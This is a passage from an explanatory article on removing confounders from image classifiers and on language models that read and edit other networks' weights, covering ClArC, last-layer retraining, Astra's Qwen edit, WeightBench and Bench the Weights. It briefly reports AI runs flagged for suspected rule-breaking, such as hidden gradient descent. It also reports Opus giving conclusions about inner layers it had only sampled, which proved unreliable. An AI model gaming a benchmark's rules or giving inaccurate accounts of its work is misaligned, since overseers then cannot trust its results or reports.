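A feature for towers, which occurred in pictures of both churches and old petrol pumps, is closer to a confounder. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the network could also recognise by other features, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly, apparently because the network had been using towers as evidence against chainsaws. Suppressing a feature can therefore reveal which classes depend on it, but the experiment doesn't show that removing a confounder improves the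 classifier on new photographs.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

A projection can also stop a network from learning a new shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without changing the training data. It removes chosen directions from a language model's activations during further training and stops removing them once training ends.

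Suppose every ripe fruit in the new data is both red and soft, with "red" along (1, 0) and "soft" along (0, 1). Each ripe fruit has activations (1, 1), so gradient descent raises the weights for both concepts equally. Projecting out "red" during training changes the activations to (0, 1), so only the weight for "soft" rises. When the projection is later removed, the network relies on redness no more than it did before.

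In one of three tests, the method reduced an unwanted side effect of fine-tuning about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. The method needs no labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, but somebody has to recognise the directions that cause it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, freeze the layers before a ClArC projection because further training might lead those layers to represent the confounder along a different direction, which the projection would not remove.

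### When retraining the last layer is enough

A much simpler remedy leaves the concept in the network and retrains only the classifier head, using equal numbers of examples with and without the confounder in each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives evidence for why this can work. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their type, either land or water. Networks trained on these pictures could recognise birds without backgrounds, but did badly when the bird and the background conflicted, because they gave too much weight to the background.

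*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% on images of water birds over land, and from 64.4% to 85.8% on images of malignant skin lesions without a coloured patch. The paper questions whether these gains mean the network has stopped using every unwanted feature, since the layers that detect patches stay the same.

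Delzer and Bender compared this method with ClArC when examples are scarce. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each rare combination of class and confounder, so the balanced set for retraining the head had 32 images. They also tested a successor to ClArC that fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to u. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations.

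| Task and confounder | No correction | Last layer | Projection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Smiling faces; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Tumour tissue; image colour, strong link | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Tumour tissue; image colour, weaker link | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Growth stage of egg follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

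The tissue images come from two hospitals. Images from one are pinker, and images from the other are more purple. When hospital and diagnosis were strongly linked, with 98% of tumour images from one hospital and 98% of healthy images from the other, projection did clearly better than retraining the head. With the weaker link, half of the healthy images came from each hospital, and the two methods did about the same.

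Retraining the head did best of these three methods on the follicles, where it had 93 images per combination instead of eight. The network had also classified only 81.6% of those images correctly beforehand, so there were still errors to correct. In most of the other tasks, the network had already memorised the 32 images, which left almost no error. Retraining on photographs kept out of the original training would probably have helped. But the follicle test set had only about 150 images, so small differences there mean little.

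ClArC needs more labels than the eight rare examples, because the user also has to choose a layer. Delzer and Bender chose it using validation sets that usually contained two images of each rare combination. In one task, layer 1 did best on these images, but layer 6 did best on the test set. On the follicles, they computed u with a linear classifier because it did better on the validation images, and projection scored 76.6%. Computing u as a difference of averages would have raised this to 81.1%. A clinic with about a hundred new, labelled photographs for each combination could reasonably start by retraining the last layer. With only a handful, projection is probably the better choice, especially for a simple cue such as colour or brightness.

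## Describing the change in words and letting a language model edit the weights

Making a classifier ignore a band-aid requires someone to choose a layer, a way of computing the direction and a strength. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed leaving such choices to a language model. In their procedure, called weight-space programming, a person describes the goal, and the language model inspects the target network, changes its weights and tests the result.

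A small network's weights fit into the prompt as text. For larger networks, the editing model works in a Python session. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for its version of the procedure. The editing model must find out what goes wrong inside a network on a given kind of task and repair it. It can read and overwrite most of the weights, run up to 300 pieces of analysis code, and make 50 requests to run the network. Each request counts as one forward pass, even if it covers hundreds of practice questions. The editing model may not train the network or fit weights to a loss step by step.

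### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The best-known edit repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often gets stuck repeating phrases such as "wait, let me verify" until it runs out of space, according to TabbyML's online demonstration, *Weight-Space Playground*.

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at maths. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit using the published logs:

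1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text reasoned productively and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer.
3. It took the difference of averages between the looping and the productive texts, scaled to length 1, as a direction u for "looping".
4. It turned to the second weight matrix of the feed-forward part in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of this matrix is what one hidden unit adds to the residual stream when it is active.
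5. In each layer, it took the 64 columns that added the most of u on looping text, and replaced each one with w′ = w − 6(u · w)u.

The last step would be an ordinary projection if the strength were 1. A strength of 6 reverses the part of the column along u and makes it five times as large. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (1, 0.5), then u · w is 1 and the new column is (−2.6, −4.3). The component along u changes from 1 to −5, so the unit now pushes the model away from looping five times as strongly as it used to push towards it. The part of the column at right angles to u stays the same.

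Astra found the strength and the columns by trial and error on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, strength 1 | 33% |
| All columns, strength 2 | 43% |
| All columns, strength 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, strength 6 | 55% |

The random direction had little effect, so the gain came from u and not from disturbing these layers.

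The final edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical skill. They also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, but its score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to Maier. A comparable target for the grower would be a classifier that already detects the green patch at the stem but gives it too little weight. If the classifier has never learned to detect the patch, this kind of repair has no existing ability to strengthen.

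Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the search for this small change took 158 turns of conversation, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours spent waiting for a service outage to end. In experiments by Takehi and colleagues, a larger budget of forward passes did not always help. With 25 passes instead of 50, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% that Astra achieved with 10. They ran each budget only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

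### A car that has to back up first

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a controller for a simulated car that has to back up before it can jump over a strip on the ground. After about a billion training steps, the controller still drove straight at the slope and got stuck, and failed all 256 test runs. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra received the weights, a description of the scene and of the network's inputs and outputs, and one failed attempt.

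Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the two repairs used different techniques. For the car, Astra read the controller's 172,000 weights directly, without a Python session. It changed 3.5% of them in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Here the edit produced behaviour that the controller had never shown. This is only one edit to one controller, but it fits the results for networks written from scratch, where language models did well if they knew what the inputs and outputs meant and could work out a strategy.

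### Replacing the search with a short calculation

Astra needed 15 minutes to find the looping direction u, but about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Barry noticed that the longer part is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that existing software can solve efficiently.

Let h be the activations of a layer's hidden units at one token, and let v contain one number for each column. An edit of this type adds (v · h)u to the residual stream. It should push looping tokens away from u by at least δ and move productive tokens by at most ε:

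v · h ≤ −δ for looping tokens

|v · h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

Barry's program picks the solution with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Suppose a layer has three hidden units, with activations (2, 1, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1, 1) at a productive one. Setting v to (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25) moves the looping token by −1 but also moves the productive one by −0.5. The program would return (−0.5, 0, 0), which has the same effect on the looping token and none on the productive one. With thousands of real tokens, no v meets every condition, so the program allows violations but penalizes them.

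| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well as Astra's search while changing an eighth as many weights, and each calculation took about a minute. For the automatic direction, a simple repetition detector sorted tokens from the model's own output into looping and productive ones, so no language model had to write texts. Both versions still edited the layers that Astra had chosen.

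Other work also suggests that editing the weights was not essential. Barry found that a steering vector has the same effect. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the activations. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that changing the model's settings also recovers much of the lost performance. Changing the settings is probably the easiest remedy for somebody who only wants this model to stop looping.

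Astra contributed partly through its example texts, because ZhiW found that short, artificial texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real output. Its diagnosis is less impressive, because the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem and Qwen's developers warn about it in the documentation. But Astra carried out the whole procedure, from the request to a tested edit, which would otherwise have required a researcher.

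### Three searches on one task

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches with Astra, covering seven kinds of task and two sizes of Qwen3.5 model. In six searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm a reliable improvement. The larger model, with 9 billion weights, had less room to improve. It already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, and its largest gain on any final test was 3.03 percentage points.

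Three of the searches were for edits that would improve the smaller model's maths. All three edits changed the same weight matrix. The first altered 1,023 weights and raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29.45 points, the second altered about 1 million and raised it by 5.00 points, and the third altered about 2 million and raised it by 27.30 points. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor predictor of how well an edit works.

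The least successful of the three searches began with a request focused on loops, which Hu and colleagues broadened only after 46 of the 50 forward passes. The other two searches had a broad request from the start. This one case is weak evidence for describing the desired result instead of a suspected cause.

The most successful edit also came closest to writing a concept from words. The model stores a list of numbers for each word. Astra averaged the lists for words that often express doubt, such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", and subtracted the average for words that often signal progress, such as "Therefore", "So" and "Next". It weighted the entries and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u for doubt, then subtracted u from one column of the matrix.

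Computing this direction required no example texts, but finding a suitable column required tests. Astra's first choice of column reduced the number of correct answers from 6 to 1 out of 48. With the second column, it compared several changes on the same 48 questions:

| Change to the column | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract u | 20 |
| Subtract a random direction of the same length | 10 |
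| Add half of u | 0 |
| Set the column to zero | 4 |

On 1,152 other practice questions, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. It made 19 previously correct answers wrong.

This success may not be typical. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude from a wider set of tasks that language models cannot yet patch other language models.

### Moving a bird species with five photographs

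Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, tested edits much closer to what a grower might want. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other language models edited image classifiers in response to three kinds of request:

- Move a concept to another class, for example a bird species from "land bird" to "water bird". The editing model received five images of the concept.
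- Fix a confusion in which the classifier takes one class for another. It received eight images of the first class.
- Fix a subgroup, such as sketches of one class that the classifier gets wrong. It again received eight images.

Each request also came with 64 reference images on which the classifier's predictions should stay the same. Those predictions served as the labels, so nobody had to label the images. The editing model could test the network on these images up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits.

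The request described the change in words but did not name the concept, which the five photographs defined. The editing model received only the network's responses to the photographs, not the photographs themselves, so it could not use prior knowledge of a bird species when moving it.

Both main models nearly always edited the classifier head. Opus's edits mostly resembled a simple formula. Let μ_S be the average of the features entering the head for the concept's images, and μ_R the average for the reference images. The direction is:

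d = (μ_S − μ_R) / |μ_S − μ_R|

The edit then follows the rule from the cuckoo example, with a desired margin of 1 and with d in place of the named concept "yellow beak":

w_new′ = w_new + βd,  w_old′ = w_old − βd

β = (average lead of the old class + 1) / (2 μ_S · d)

Suppose a classifier sorts tomatoes into "salad" and "sauce", and the grower wants plum tomatoes moved to "sauce". The average features are (3, 1) for the plum tomatoes and (1, 1) for the reference images, so d is (1, 0). If "salad" leads by 2 for plum tomatoes, β is 3/6, or 0.5. For an average plum tomato, the "sauce" score rises by 1.5 and the "salad" score falls by 1.5, so "sauce" now leads by 1. The edit also moves the scores of a cherry tomato with features (1, 1) by a total of 1 towards "sauce", so it changes class too if "salad" was ahead by less than 1.

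Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit on new images. When an edit moves a concept to a new class, success is the share of the concept's images that the model now puts in that class, and the side effect is the share of all other images whose prediction changes. The net score is success minus side effect. For the two kinds of repair, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong.

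On one standard bird classifier, Opus moved 51% of the new images of a species on average and changed the predictions for 10% of the other images, for a net score of 0.41. This score understates side effects because the other images far outnumber those of the species. If a species makes up 1% of the images, such an edit causes about 20 unwanted changes for every wanted one. Averaged over all tasks, the edits lowered accuracy on the full test set by three to four percentage points.

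Ropinski and Kranz also tried six fixed editing rules that needed no language model. These averaged about 0.36 on both the birds and CIFAR-100 when moving concepts in standard classifiers of the same design. Astra scored 0.40 on the birds and 0.64 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because the networks were not all trained the same way, but it suggests that using a language model to choose the edits helped on CIFAR-100 and made little difference on the birds.

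### Training a classifier to be easy to edit

In the same study, Ropinski and Kranz introduced Edit-Ready Training, which rehearses edits while the classifier is still learning. At each training step, software picks a few concepts and target classes. For each one, it computes an edit to the head from four images and applies it temporarily. The loss then has three parts:

L = error on the ordinary labels + λ₁ · error on four other images of the concept, which should now get the new class + λ₂ · change in the predictions for reference images

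Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce this loss, and the software discards the temporary edit. This is meant to teach the network features that let a small edit separate one concept from the rest. The table shows net scores for standard training and Edit-Ready Training. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Task | Astra, standard | Astra, edit-ready | Opus, standard | Opus, edit-ready |
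|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a confusion in Entity-30, a subset of ImageNet | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Move a bird species (ViT) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fix misclassified sketches (ViT) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Edit-Ready Training helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. An older method that rehearses gradient steps averaged 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus, and its difference from Edit-Ready Training could be due to chance. Neither method prevented the loss of overall accuracy.

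To practise moving a species, the software also needs labels showing which training images contain that species, even if the classifier only has to distinguish land birds from water birds. An edit with five photographs therefore relies on many existing species labels. These don't have to include the species being edited, though. Most of the benefit remained when Ropinski and Kranz rehearsed without the species they later moved.

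### Sixteen examples compared with training

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares weight edits with gradient training on the same examples. The six tasks include turning a word into its opposite and a country into its capital. An editing model received 16 input-answer pairs and had to make a small language model do the task without examples in its prompt.

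In most of the edits, the editing model put the 16 examples in the small model's prompt, measured how they shifted the residual stream, and wrote this shift into the weights. The sparsest edits did this with a few hidden units that respond to the format of the prompt. In terms of keys and values, the format is the key and the shift is the value.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 pairs in the prompt, no edit | 89.3% |
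| Four kinds of gradient training on the 16 pairs | 86.5–88.2% |
| Astra's edits | 92.6% |
| Astra's edits, using no task data except the 16 pairs | 81.0% |

Astra's advantage came from its prior knowledge of the tasks, since editing models often added correct pairs. Without such additions, its edits did worse than training. When Skianis and Likas gave three of the training methods extra pairs written by the editing models, these methods reached 88.2–90.7%.

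In another version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon received a one-sentence description of the task and 16 inputs without answers. Its edits reached 94% in the 14 of 18 runs it finished, or 83% when the unfinished runs are included as they stood. A description can therefore replace labels, but here the language model could supply the answers itself, as it can for a question like the capital of France. It could not supply a grower's judgments of the ripeness of a new variety unless the grower could explain how to make them.

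### Systems trained to turn descriptions into weights

Program-as-Weights (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model, called a compiler, to produce the weight changes. The compiler has 4 billion weights and was trained on 10 million examples. Given a description of a task, such as finding the important lines in a computer log, it produces an adapter, a compact set of changes applied on top of the fixed weights of a smaller language model. An adapter of rank 16, for example, amounts to 16 rank-one edits to each matrix it changes. With these adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the performance of a 32-billion-weight model that received its instructions in the prompt.

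The user needs no training examples, but the developers needed 10 million to train the compiler, which can then be used for many tasks. Weight-space programming can start with a network the editing model has never seen, but the model must then investigate that network, sometimes for hours. The compiler doesn't need to do this because it always writes for the same small model.

*NeuroGen* (2025) describes a related system in which a language model generates the weights of small networks. The model first trains on the saved weights of other networks, then learns to generate new weights from a description of the data, the task and the network's layout.

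### What the person still decides

The person has to say which repairs are acceptable. An easy way to stop long answers would be to make the model skip its reasoning or end it early regardless of the problem, so Hu and colleagues ruled this out. A grower might similarly rule out an edit that makes the classifier call every dark fruit ripe.

The choice of examples matters even when there are only five. If all five photographs of a species show the bird on water, the edit may also affect other birds photographed on water. Someone who knows the field can choose photographs with different backgrounds, or add water scenes to the reference images.

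The acceptance test affects which edit the language model makes. Skianis and Likas usually told the editing models about only one prompt format. When they rephrased the prompts as questions and answers, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a rank-one change found by gradient training. They then showed the editing model four wordings and told it that its score would be the average over all of them. That average rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

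A test also has to include behaviour outside the task. One of Gemini's edits for arithmetic scored 100% on new numbers but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to 752,686, so the model could no longer predict such text at all.

Testing may require more labels than the edit itself. The prompt by Hu and colleagues gives the standard error of a measured accuracy as about 50/√n percentage points for n answers. This is about 7 points with 50 labelled photographs and 2.2 with 500. Comparing the old and new networks on the same photographs usually reduces the error. The grower can also look for side effects by running both networks on unlabelled photographs and inspecting only those whose prediction has changed.

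## How well language models read and repair weights

A language model that edits an image classifier returns new weights and usually an explanation of them. It may have understood the network, or it may have tried changes until one raised the score. An edit based on a correct understanding should also work on photographs that nobody tested, while one found by search may fit only the photographs used in the search.

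### Naming a game from its weights

Takehi and colleagues tested reading separately from editing. They trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, put each network's weights into a prompt as text, and asked GPT-6 Astra which game the network played. Astra had to answer in a single reply, without any tools. It named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout. It also named the shapes that three small image generators draw (a circle, a triangle and a square).

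The prompt gave a lot away. Each game network sees a 10 × 10 board through five channels with names such as "agent" and "obstacles". That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights start from an input whose meaning Astra knew. The map that Goedecke drew in a few lines of Python reduces the 32 weights from each input to one number:

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

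For Breakout, the large values in the "agent" channel form a line along the bottom of the board, where the paddle moves. Training changes only the weights for squares that the paddle visits, so a map of these weights mostly shows where things were during training. The image generators are similarly easy to read starting from the output, because their last layer connects directly to pixels. Maier notes that Astra described outlines, although these generators draw filled shapes.

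Astra did use the weight values, though. Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test three times per network, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were right 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. But on the team's own games, such as Whac-A-Mole, Astra often named a familiar game whose rules did not fit.

A few correct answers can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave a much smaller model one attempt each at identifying Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from weights. It named all three, after 46 to 65 minutes of reasoning per game. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right only 38% of the time over 33 attempts at each of the four games, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

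Weights written by a language model are easier to read than weights learned in training. Opus and Astra could translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python even when Goworek and colleagues told them nothing about the game. Few of that network's weights are nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights in a trained network are. A grower's classifier will normally have trained weights.

In a task closer to what people want to know about a language model, Astra had to say which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. It failed all four attempts when it could analyse the weights in Python but not run the models. It was then allowed to run up to 16 texts and see the attention patterns, which show where each position in a text takes information from, and it chose correctly for all three pairs. Guessing would achieve this one time in eight.

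### Would a researcher do as well?

Goedecke considers reading a game from the first layer without Python impressive mental arithmetic, but argues that a competent researcher could have done everything in the study, including the repair that stopped Qwen from repeating itself. Goedecke expects language models to help AI research by improving training rather than editing weights, much as programmers write source code and compile it instead of editing the compiled file.

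Astra analysed three small language models in Python and identified exactly which attention heads copy earlier text, with no false positives. This is one of the stronger reading results, but it supports Goedecke's objection, because Astra used a method from research that people had published. Even so, a grower with no researcher to ask would be well served by a program that works like a competent researcher.

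Honnibal's objection matters more for the question of trust. The study presents reading and repair as one ability, but Astra had very different kinds of access in different experiments:

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the car controller | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | From 0% to 100% success |
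| Name a text model's language | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Find the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Stop Qwen's loops | 800 million | Python, 50 forward passes | Maths accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Only the first three tasks involved reading raw weights, and none of those weights came from a language model. Astra's success at naming games is therefore weak evidence about whether it understood Qwen.

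The car controller is Takehi and colleagues' best answer to this objection. Astra wrote the repair in one attempt and could not run the controller, so it cannot have found the repair by testing changes one by one. This is good evidence that Astra understood the controller, though it comes from a single small network. The Qwen repair is not such evidence, because Astra found much of it by trial and error.

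### Correct sums and wrong names

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) removed the labels that had helped Astra. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five image datasets and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as text. The prompt named the input channels only as red, green and blue and did not name the classes. Opus had no tools.

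Opus was good at calculations on individual layers. For example, many classifiers contain a step called batch normalisation, which keeps a running measure r of how much each activation varies. In common software r starts at 1, and every training step mixes in a new measurement s:

r ← 0.9r + 0.1s

Where s is small, r is close to 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps. Opus used this kind of reasoning to correctly infer that one network had received only about three training steps.

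Opus also tried to work out whether a network had been trained on colour pictures. One set of training pictures showed Japanese characters in grey, so the red, green and blue inputs were always identical. Training on such pictures changes the weights for all three channels by the same amount, so the gap between a red weight and the matching green one stays the same. The software draws the starting weights between −1/√27 and 1/√27, because each unit in the first layer has 27 inputs (3 × 3 pixels in three colours). The gap can therefore never exceed 2/√27, or about 0.385. Opus found no larger gap and correctly concluded that the pictures had no colour.

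The conclusion was right, but the test was weak. Ahmed found that two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also had no gap above 0.383. A small gap therefore does not rule out training on colour images, though a large gap proves it.

Opus did much worse when it had to say what the numbers meant. In a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, it noticed that the last layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the four vehicle classes in the standard order, differently from the six animal classes. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't affect the network's accuracy. Opus found the new group but still named the classes by the standard order, so it labeled cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

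Opus's most striking mistake was on a network that sorted satellite images into six types of land, such as trees, roads and water, with 99.57% accuracy. Opus identified it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. It had correctly found a feature that responds to green and makes output 4 more likely, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees".

In several replies, Opus wrote that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Conclusions from these samples were unreliable. In one reply about cats and dogs, Opus looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for each class was strongest at the top of the picture, where it expected heads and ears. Across all 78 units, it was strongest in the second row from the top.

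The audit does not contradict the results for Astra, because Ahmed tested a different model, ran most conditions only once and did not test editing. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights through several layers without a calculator, but an editor with Python would not have to work that way. A grower can avoid the naming mistakes by listing what each output stands for. Wrong accounts of the inner layers are harder to prevent, because the grower cannot check them against a list.

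### WeightBench and impossible edits

WeightBench, by Marasini and colleagues, covers a wider range of work. Its 42 tasks fall into five tracks: reading weights, repairing networks, recognising impossible edits, writing networks from zero, and compressing networks without data. The score starts with the gain on the task, as a share of the possible gain, and multiplies it by three penalties:

- A loss of 10 percentage points on other abilities reduces the score by 20%, and further losses reduce it further.
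- Using the whole allowance of weight changes reduces it by 10%.
- Using the whole allowance of tests and forward passes also reduces it by 10%.

Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible gain, lowers performance elsewhere by 10 points, and uses half of the allowed changes and all of the allowed tests. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.41. Because the penalties multiply the gain, an edit that achieves nothing scores zero, even if it is tiny and harmless.

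| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Repairing | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Writing from zero | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Compressing | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The two stronger models wrote small game-playing networks well without running them. They were much worse at patching language models, and their edits tended to damage the patched models' other abilities. Four of the repair tasks involved models that repeat themselves, like Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of these tasks and Sonnet on one. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt any of the four, which inflates its average.

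The track on impossible edits mixes requests that need knowledge the network never acquired with requests that are possible but difficult. A good editor would refuse the first kind and attempt the second. The Claude models scored about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the grower asks for more weight on the green patch at the stem, these models cannot reliably tell from the weights whether the classifier detects the patch. The grower would have to test the classifier on photographs with and without the patch.

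The benchmark's scores are hard to compare with other results. It did not test GPT-6 Astra. Software flagged some runs for possible rule-breaking, such as hidden gradient descent, and these count as zero until a person reviews them. Seven of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38 runs count as zero for this reason, which may partly explain its score of 0.26. For half of the tasks, the only reference solution relied on something the language models could not use, such as fitting by gradient descent. Some low scores may therefore come from tasks that nobody knows how to solve under the benchmark's rules.

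### Forty-two networks with planted faults

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) took 42 public networks with 1 million to 230 million weights, including language models and image classifiers. A language model planted two or three faults in each network, which together affected at most 3% of its weights. The faults move weights, change their order or reverse their signs, but delete none, so there is always a known, exact repair.

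The editing model receives the faulty network and the score of a healthy one with the same design, but nobody tells it that anything has changed. It has 25 minutes of working time and 50 forward passes. It can run Python but not train, and can edit up to 3% of the weights. The researchers measure the repair on examples that the model has not seen:

recovery = (repaired score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

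If the faults reduce a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair raises it to 49%, the repair regains 37 of the 59 percentage points lost, a recovery of 63%. A problem counts as solved at 75% recovery. The table shows six of the 19 models tested.

| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved | Recovery on image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% | 59.8% |
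| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

No model released before September 2026 solved more than one of the 42 problems. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, solved 29%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, solved 73%. Eleven problems were not solved by any model.

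On a subset of nine problems, increasing the time limit from 25 minutes to two hours raised Gemini 4 Neon's recovery from 25% to 83% and Opus 5.5's from 27% to 58%. The longer runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50, but passes had not been the bottleneck, since Neon typically used only 14 in the short runs. The two-hour figures are more relevant to a grower with one classifier to repair.

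### Undoing a correct repair

Most models found the faults more often than they repaired them. Thirteen of the 19 edited a faulty part or named a faulty layer in at least two thirds of their attempts. This measure is lenient because the faults often affect many layers. The layers Claude Sonnet 5.5 named were faulty 84% of the time, but a similar layer picked at random would have been faulty 63% of the time. Sonnet named faulty layers about as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra but solved only 3.6% of the problems.

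The most common failure was to make a correct repair and then undo it. Faro and colleagues chose faults so that repairing any one recovers less than 20% of the loss. For example, suppose a fruit is ripe if it is both red and soft, and a unit computes this with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. If the planted faults reverse the signs of both weights, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged because the unit still cannot reach its threshold.

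| State of the unit | Weights | Sum for a ripe fruit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 2 | Ripe |
| Both faults | −1, −1 | −2 | Unripe |
| One fault repaired | 1, −1 | 0 | Unripe |
| Both repaired | 1, 1 | 2 | Ripe |

The first repair raises the sum from −2 to 0, halfway to the threshold. The unit still classifies every fruit as unripe, so its accuracy doesn't change, and an editor that checks only accuracy will treat the repair as a mistake. The editor has to check the sum as well to detect the progress.

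In the benchmark, 85% of the correct edits that models undid had not improved the score. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of their correct edits that did not improve the score, while most other models kept between a quarter and a third. In one text classifier, Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both repaired the first fault. Fable undid the repair because the score had not changed, while Astra kept it because the layers now resembled healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem.

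This is some of the clearest evidence that understanding matters, since a search guided only by the score would discard these repairs. However, the faults are artificial and of one general kind. A classifier that relies on band-aids has no original weights to restore, and repairing it depends on someone's judgement about what it should use instead. High recovery in this benchmark does not show that a model can make such an edit.

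### What a user can trust

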